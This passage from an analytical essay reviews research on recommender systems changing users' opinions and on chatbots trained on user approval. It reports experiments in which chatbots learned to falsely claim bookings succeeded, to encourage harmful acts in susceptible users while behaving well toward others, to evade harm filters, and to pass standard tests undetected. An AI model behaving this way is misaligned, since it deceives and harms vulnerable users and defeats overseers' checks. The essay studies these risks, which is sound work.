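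Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, so that weak learning could not hide the incentive to tamper with users. Larger systems use neural networks without that guarantee. The gain from tampering was modest. A simple alternative, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy when a gentler one was nearly as good. However, the alternative's random phase would also have polarised users by accident, by showing them some opposing posts.

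### Penalising changes in preferences

One response is to forecast how a recommender would change its users and penalize it for some of that change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on simulated users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle and all start near 130°. Users shift their tastes towards what they expect the feed to offer. Those with tastes around 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

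Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at that moment, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items. They call the changes in taste under a random feed natural preference shifts. A third recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of all three scores, which penalises it for moving users' tastes away from their original tastes and from those they would have developed with a random feed.

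| Recommender | Score by current tastes | By original tastes | By natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The second recommender got the most engagement, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also changed its users' tastes, though less. This supports the argument of an earlier paper from the project, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), that making a system short-sighted does not prevent unwanted shifts.

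The third recommender's high total is unsurprising, since it trained on that total. Its engagement is more informative, at 30% below the unpenalised version's and also below the short-sighted one's. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that picks between versions by engagement, as Meta did with its chatbot characters, would reject the penalised one.

Real developers cannot see users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users were shown and what they chose, and used it in place of the users. This required assuming a formula for how tastes lead to choices. A penalised recommender trained on this substitute scored a total of 15.52 with the original simulated users, close to the 16.05 in the table. The substitute was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It gave a manipulative, unpenalised recommender a total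 of 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36, though it still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

The reference points are also debatable. Scoring by users' original tastes discourages even welcome changes, and few people would call a random feed natural. Carroll and colleagues add the scores together partly to avoid relying on any one imperfect standard. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting will be like that.

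### Users played by language models

The users in all these studies follow a few equations. More recent simulations use language models to simulate the users, which makes their reactions richer and harder to predict. The researchers still decide what a simulated user remembers, what it can do, and whether its tastes can change.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, gave language models the purchase histories of about 4,900 Amazon customers who bought office products and 19,400 who bought toys. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender offered every simulated user five products, the user chose one, and the recommender was then retrained on the choices. Every five cycles, each language model rewrote its user's profile based on recent choices.

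None of the recommenders was rewarded for changing users, yet in most cases the lists came to cover fewer product categories. Different users' lists also became more alike. By the last cycle for office products, the average overlap between two users' lists was 0.223 with a standard recommender called SASRec. (Two lists of five with two products in common overlap by 0.25.) It was only 0.064 with OneRec, which generates a code for each product piece by piece, as a language model generates text. For toys, OneRec's final overlap was slightly higher than SASRec's, so its advantage was not consistent. The design may exaggerate the narrowing, because in every cycle users had to choose one of five products, and their choice counted as a vote for it even if they disliked all five.

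*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 users who discussed remote work. Fixed rules connected similar users or showed them each other's posts. Opinions were scored from −1 to 1, and their final variance was 0.64 without recommendations and between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them. Part of the increase came from users seeing more posts. When the number of posts was equalised, the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Because the recommender did not learn, the increase is again a side effect.

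The same study measured how the simulated users reacted to individual posts. After a post from the opposing side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% of cases when DeepSeek's model played them and in 40% when GPT-4o-mini did. This backlash came from the language models, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans had to write it into their simulation. But if a recommender were trained on these users, its reward for polarising them would depend on which language model played them.

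Researchers have begun to train systems on simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes recommenders that learn from the engagement a language model predicts. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 1,000 simulated users to train a platform's policy on what to recommend and whose posts to show. This training is meant to influence users, by encouraging contact between people who disagree and limiting misinformation. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) uses simulated audiences to train language models, which are closer to chatbots than recommenders are.

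A learner trained on simulated users can only find opportunities that the simulation contains. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds that users simulated by current language models give realistic short-term responses but fail to capture fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. A simulation can also contain opportunities that do not exist with real users. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when researchers make simulated users more active, they interact with items that do not suit them in order to keep browsing, and their satisfaction scores still rise. A recommender trained on those scores could learn to prolong sessions with poor recommendations.

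Most simulated users also never notice that a system is changing them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which some users click less as their opinions drift from their starting point. Their opinions drift less than those of users who keep clicking at the same rate, but they eventually stop clicking altogether and lose the benefit of the recommendations. If enough people behaved this way, training a recommender for long-term engagement would favour recommendations that shift opinions less.

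*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) tests users simulated by language models against real trials of food recommendations. It lists lasting changes in users' preferences among the features its simulator still needs, and describes them as especially important if developers use the simulator to train systems that influence users over time. A recommender trained in a simulator without these changes could not learn to exploit them, but its training would not discourage it from causing them either.

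## What field studies of recommender systems show

Simulated users change in whatever way their programmers choose, but Stuart Russell claims in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommenders are already changing real users. He writes that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. People with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so in his account the algorithm learns to make users more extreme. He lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes the passage.

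zdgroff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would be small compared with random variation and with the gain from showing people what they already want. Another forum user, reallyeli, has a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political posts, so the algorithm shows more of them, and some readers become more extreme as a result. Users change in both accounts, but only in Russell's does the change help to explain why the algorithm behaves as it does.

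reallyeli also suggests a way to tell the two apart. Imagine that extreme posts had no effect on how predictable people are. If training would still produce a recommender that favours those posts, because they get clicks straight away, then Russell's explanation is unnecessary. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering relies on a similar comparison, which is just as hard to make on a real platform.

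Parts of Russell's claim are easier to test. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divide the loop into three causal links: what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. As of April 2023, the researchers knew of no field study that covered the whole loop. Russell's claim also requires a fourth link, in which training favours a recommender because it has changed its users.

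### From clicks to the feed

Engineers design recommenders to show people more of what they engage with. As expected, bots that watch a certain kind of video on YouTube and TikTok tend to get more of it. But Stray and colleagues warn that bots have more rigid habits than people, so experiments with them can overstate how much extreme content a recommender would show a person. The effect may also wear off. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which bots with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and the old history quickly stopped affecting YouTube's recommendations.

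*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides a stronger test, using the feeds of 806 real Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

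The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A positive number means the answer was higher for the algorithm's choices.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | 0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | 0.27 |
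| Reader's feelings towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. The political posts the algorithm selected therefore seem to have matched what people did better than what they said they wanted. People followed the same accounts in both timelines, so their choice of accounts alone cannot explain the extra anger in the algorithmic one.

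When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted to see, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with a larger supply might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

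Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The third feed gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to posts likely to start a constructive conversation. People using it saw less toxic content without having to rate every post, and they enjoyed the platform just as much.

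### From the feed to opinions

The largest experiments on opinions took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Yet the change had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

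*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test of the echo chamber idea. The researchers studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for some of them, made content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics less prominent. The share of content from such sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% for the control group. After up to three months, the researchers detected no change in any of eight measures, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 55% of it.

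A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced the amount of political news but had no significant effect on polarisation, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Iyer also quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

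Experiments on video recommendations have also found little effect on opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. Some participants got recommendations that mostly agreed with the last video they had watched, while others got an equal mix of views. The four experiments involved about 9,000 people, who watched for 23 minutes on average, according to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Opinions barely moved in that time, apart from a slight shift to the right among conservatives. The recommendations did change which videos people chose and how long they stayed, according to the 2023 working paper, which covers three of the experiments.

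### Two experiments that did change opinions

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, focused on posts that seemed especially likely to make people hostile. According to their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a language model scored political posts on X for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four of these features down some people's feeds and added more such posts to other people's.

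The study included 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days of normal use, the altered feeds ran for a week. People whose extension hid most of the hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more of them ended up 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare shifts of this size with about three years of change in American public opinion. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about five points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about five among those who saw more, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions.

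These effects are small and imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change in attitudes lasted. But most participants noticed no change in their feeds, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of posts can affect opinions, but it doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

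In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of both switching it on and switching it off.

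Switching the recommender system on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

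This difference probably arises because people follow new accounts while using the algorithm. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who were not. Gauthier and colleagues then compared what each group would see in a chronological feed. It contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had been using the algorithm, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts.

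Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing a loop in the field. The algorithm changed what people saw, which changed whom they followed, which in turn changed what they would see later. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they read. The asymmetry persisted when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background factors, but personality could still explain part of it.

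### Why a null result over weeks is limited

The experiment on X suggests one explanation for the null results on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's researchers removed the algorithm from people who had already used it, perhaps for years. If the algorithm had mainly influenced whom they followed, most of its effect would have remained. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. However, Nyhan and colleagues measured different attitudes and changed the feed in a different way.

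Slow effects would be even harder to detect. Suppose a feed shifts people's opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month. The total depends on how much of the earlier change survives:

| | 3 months | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| 10% of the accumulated effect fades each month | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A three-month experiment like those at Meta would probably detect no effect in either case, but after ten years the effect would be twelve times as large in the first as in the second. These figures are only illustrative. A null result makes large, rapid effects on the average user less plausible, which counts against the more dramatic versions of Russell's claim, but it is not evidence that a slow effect exists.

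An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If one user in fifty moved by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.04 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues name rare large effects and gradual ones as possible reasons why studies find so little. To detect the rare effects, researchers would need to identify vulnerable groups in advance or follow far more people.

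Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* points out that surveys of stable attitudes seldom respond to short-term changes in a product. On X, for example, opinions about the news changed but party loyalty didn't. The article also argues against using a chronological feed as the baseline, because the result depends on which posts are eligible to appear in it. A feed of friends' original posts would be very different from one that included everything from pages and groups.

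People can also compensate for a change to one feed by using other platforms more. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that users with chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. Some of them therefore moved from one algorithmic feed to another.

### When publishers and parties adapt

Experiments that change individual feeds miss another route for influence, because everyone in them reads posts by people who already know what the algorithm rewards. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would prioritize posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes the results, based on internal documents. In one version of the scoring system, a like was worth one point, an emoji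 reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty.

Publishers and politicians soon noticed which posts did well. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new system rewarded divisive material and put pressure on his staff to produce more of it. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its total because of the change.

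This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The Polish figure was the team's own estimate, and a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning. Politics might have become more hostile even without the new scores. But publishers and parties could see their results every day and had an obvious reason to copy what worked.

The ranking model changed what people posted without having an incentive to. It predicted reactions to posts, and people who wanted attention looked for posts that would rank well. Their new posts and the reactions to them became data for later models, so this is an auto-induced distributional shift.

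It also makes the comparisons with chronological feeds harder to interpret. If an algorithm leads everyone to write angrier posts, a chronological feed will contain angrier posts too. The gap of 0.47 standard deviations that Milli and colleagues found would then understate the algorithm's total effect on the anger in people's feeds. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to compare whole communities or countries with different ranking systems, so that writers as well as readers could adapt.

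### Whether changed users are better for the platform

Russell's mechanism works only if the change in users raises the score. Time spent on the platform is an ambiguous measure of this. On X, switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. But the algorithm also showed people more popular posts, averaging about 13,200 likes compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. People could have used X more because the posts were more interesting, even if their tastes hadn't changed.

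There is less research on how opinions affect engagement. People tend to prefer material they agree with, but Stray and colleagues describe this tendency as weak on average. Strong partisans can even be more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side. This complicates Russell's claim that extremists are easier to predict. A committed partisan might reliably click on attacks on the opposing party, or might read both sides in order to argue.

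The experiment with hostile posts on X provides some evidence that polarising people does not greatly increase engagement. Both versions of the feed changed attitudes, but neither significantly affected time spent on X, number of visits, or rates of liking and resharing, according to the preprint. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. An algorithm that favours political posts for their engagement could therefore show people more hostile ones even if the hostility itself adds no engagement. However, rates of liking and resharing were higher with more hostile posts, though not significantly, and a week is too short to tell whether users who become more hostile are more likely to keep using X.

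Nyhan and colleagues found that Facebook users who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources engaged with a larger share of those they did see. Familiar views may have become more attractive when they were scarce, or the remaining posts may have been better. The users' attitudes did not detectably change, so clicks alone are poor evidence of what people think.

Some people also click strategically. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give the example of a Facebook user who doesn't click on an interesting post, to avoid being shown too many similar ones. They cite research in which TikTok users changed how they scrolled after learning that the app used their scrolling to choose videos. In their mathematical model, this behaviour can help a platform while its algorithm stays the same, but it makes the data misleading when the platform tries to predict how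 people would react to a different algorithm. So if people's clicks become more predictable, the reason might be that they have learned to control the feed, not that it has changed their tastes.

zdgroff proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give one group a recommender and leave another without it, then put both groups in the same environment and compare how predictable their choices were. The common environment matters because it would separate a change in people from a change in what the recommender offers. None of the feed experiments above included this step.

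### Whether training rewards changing people

A shift in opinion is not evidence that training selected an algorithm for causing it. X's algorithm could have made people more conservative because conservative posts attracted more reactions, because the company wanted to promote them, or because of an accident in the data. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study had found a preference for right-wing content on Twitter in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Russell's account would also require that readers' new opinions led to later engagement and that training rewarded the algorithm for that engagement.

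Whether it could get such credit depends on the period over which training measures a recommendation's effects. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement with each one, such as replying or lingering on it for two minutes. A model trained this way, like the chatbot retrained every month, gets no credit for later effects, such as a tweet making someone more likely to click a month afterwards.

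Some platforms have trained recommender systems to maximize rewards over longer periods. Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described one for YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). It used reinforcement learning, with rewards added up over four to ten hours. This could reward a recommendation for making someone want to watch more that evening, but it could not directly reward a shift in political opinion that took seven weeks to affect viewing.

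Cai and colleagues trained a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, to shorten the time between users' visits, and the company used it in its app (*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, 2023). This training could reward effects that lasted from one visit to the next, including habits. But people also return sooner to an app that has become better at finding videos they like, so a higher return rate does not show whether users formed a habit or the recommendations improved.

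A commenter on zdgroff's post points to a Facebook paper about a reinforcement learning system the company tried for notifications. The system's method could plan several steps ahead, so if the information available to it reflected users' preferences, it would in theory have had an incentive to change them. But the commenter couldn't tell from the paper whether a method that accounted for only the immediate response would have worked just as well.

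Tests that compare versions of a recommender can reward influence on people that takes longer to appear, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. Milli and colleagues say platforms use such tests to find ranking algorithms that keep people coming back. A month-long test can reward only effects that appear within the month, unless the company keeps measuring and uses the later results to choose again.

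The gain in engagement on X shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. If X's engineers had run the same experiment and measured only use, they would have kept the algorithm that changed people's opinions. They would also have kept it if opinions had stayed the same and the extra use had come entirely from more entertaining posts.

### Which links have support

Field studies support the idea that people's engagement affects what they see, and the experiments on X show that what people see can affect their opinions. The effects on opinion are modest and depend on the platform, the posts and the attitude in question. It is less clear whether people whose opinions change engage more, and none of these studies tested whether they become more predictable under the same conditions.

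None of these studies has tested whether a commercial platform's training favoured a recommender for changing its users. A company could train two recommenders on the same data, one for immediate engagement and one for engagement over several months, and give them to separate groups of users. It could then survey both groups and show them identical feeds for a period to see whether the second group's tastes had changed more. To find out whether training had rewarded that change, the company would also need to estimate how much of the later engagement came from new tastes and how much from better recommendations. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they can alter a feed with a browser extension but can't retrain the system behind it.

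## Chatbots trained on what users approve of

After a language model has learned to predict the next word, developers train it further to turn it into a chatbot. Anyone can download a small model and do this later training using people's reactions, real or simulated. Researchers can therefore test whether the training rewards a system for influencing the people who score it, which the field studies could not test.

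In next-word training on existing text, the model's prediction has no effect on the word that follows. In the later stage, the model writes an answer, a person reads it, and the person's reaction becomes the score. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) the average rating that people give that answer. The model's overall rating is the sum of π(*y*) × *r*(*y*) over all possible answers. A small change in the model's parameters changes this overall rating by

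the average, over the model's own answers, of *r*(*y*) × d ln π(*y*).

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase this quantity, so answers with above-average ratings become more common. A forecaster's influence on the outcome was a separate term that ordinary gradient training left out, but a chatbot's influence on the reader is already included in *r*(*y*). An answer may earn a high rating because it is correct, flatters the reader, or leaves the reader with a false impression, and the update is the same in each case. For any influence that takes effect before the rating arrives, the incentive is revealed as well as present.

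An answer can earn a high rating by suiting people as they already are or by changing what they believe or do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) study what they call feedback gaming, in which a model raises people's approval by influencing or misleading them rather than by doing the task better. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in someone's values.

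### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Their main experiments began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters that had already had safety training. Another copy of the model supplied the users' ratings in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied them in the fourth. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, all with new opening situations, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, and the updated chatbot began the next round.

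In the therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling, drinking or violent anger and approved of replies that supported what they were tempted to do, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit suggested selling medicine from her workplace to pay for tickets, the chatbot praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid notice. In the political setting, it inferred users' views from their questions and learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. These users already wanted the answers they got, and each conversation ended after a single reply. Training therefore selected for pleasing answers, and any influence on what users did next was a side effect.

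The booking setting rewarded deception. Users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always failed, but only the chatbot could see the error message. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to report a successful booking, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. The false report raised the rating because the user believed it, so training selected for influencing the user's beliefs.

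In the advice setting, training favored replies that influenced what users did. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, and GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely they were to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and give better ratings in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and make users more likely to go ahead. In one conversation, it told a transplant patient that missing a dose of an anti-rejection drug would probably make little difference. The patient skipped the dose and felt wonderful, and the chatbot congratulated them.

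Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all of these conversations, apart from some requests for advice and an existing tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It began with random variation in the chatbot's replies, some of which happened to be slightly more encouraging and got better ratings. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. The behaviour sometimes carried over to new settings. For example, a chatbot trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

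### When few users are susceptible

Most people who ask a therapist about their drinking don't want encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users approved of encouragement, while the others approved of compassionate replies that set limits. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as easily led and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

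For example, a restaurant owner told this chatbot that he shouted at his staff and his wife, and asked how to stop. The chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when his profile described him as willing to do so. When the profile instead described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the chatbot blamed his staff and family and told him to yell at them more.

A simple calculation explains why the small share did not protect these users. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and frank advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and frank advice 8:

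| What the chatbot does | Average rating, 2% gameable | Average rating, 50% gameable |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone frank advice | 7.92 | 6.0 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 | 6.0 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.02 | 8.5 |

Targeting gets the best rating at any share above zero, but at 2% it raises the average by only a tenth of a point, so a developer watching the average could easily miss it.

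The calculation assumes that the chatbot can tell the two kinds of user apart. In the version of their study published in 2025, Williams, Carroll and colleagues included experiments that made this harder, in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the profiles hinted at a favourite colour instead of describing character, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to use the colour, and learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the descriptions of character. In others, it had no profile and had to rely on subtle differences in users' messages or on how they responded during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

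Such mistakes would matter much more if gameable users were rare. With the ratings above, a chatbot that made them would average 7.4 when half of users are gameable, still above the 6.0 for frank advice. When 2% are gameable, it would average 7.0, compared with 7.9 for frank advice, so training would discourage that kind of targeting. The result with 2% therefore depends on clear clues about who is gameable. Real chatbots may have such clues, since some store memories of their users and many conversations are long and personal.

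In a forum post about the research, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even though Paris takes up a tiny part of its training data, and they expect it to learn about a small group of users in the same way. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were gameable, there would be 80,000 of them.

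Developers who use paid annotators avoid part of this problem. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data.

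They also had GPT-4o-mini read the best-rated conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere, and the filtering failed in two ways.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. The conversations that passed were individually acceptable, but the slightly more encouraging ones tended to get better ratings. Training on that difference made the chatbot far more encouraging than anything the filter had let through. By the end of training in the therapy setting, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation. Williams and colleagues conclude more generally that removing every harmful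 example from training data may not be enough if people consistently prefer whichever acceptable answer is closer to being harmful.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed the harm, even though it had access to the booking tool's error messages and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. It stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim to have made bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and had mentioned a worry about subtitles. The chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realise that this advice covered up an error.

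In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the research, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. Each filter removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive in place, so training produces another form that is harder to detect. The experiments followed only one such change, from lying about bookings to discouraging them, so they do not show that the process would continue indefinitely.

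### Tests that missed the change

A developer might hope to catch such a chatbot with standard tests before release. Williams and colleagues ran three. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer, and another measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The last measures how often at least one of 25 continuations of a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse:

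| Chatbot | Swayed on answers | Swayed on feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that harmed only 2% of its users scored slightly better than it had before training. The test questions contained no sign of a susceptible user, so they did not trigger the behaviour. The chatbot also trained on safety data improved on all three tests and had the best scores on two, but it was still harmful in the therapy setting. Developers who relied on these tests would have thought it safer than the original model.

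A commenter on the researchers' post asked what would happen if testers added the profile of a gameable user to every test question. One of the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse. Such a test would be easy to run, but testers would have to know which clues to include, and few would think of one like a red stress ball.

Developers also could not rely on the chatbot's own explanations. When Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained models to reason in private before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one prompt, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. In rare cases, it wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness. Training had never involved such reasoning, so the distortion was another side effect. Written reasoning may also fail to reflect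 how a model reaches its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of the model's aims.

The experiments are strong evidence that this kind of training can reveal an incentive to influence users and that small models will act on it, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would approve of, made the booking tool fail every time, and assumed that risky choices would turn out well. In most settings, the rater was a copy of the model that the chatbot started from, which may have made its approval unusually easy to get. All the models were small by current standards, and a larger one might be less affected by such training or learn subtler manipulation. Conversations in the main experiments had at most two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten was too unstable to produce much more harm, so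 influence that builds up over weeks remains untested.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI did this training on a much larger scale with real users, though it did not intend it as a test. It began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model was too eager to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

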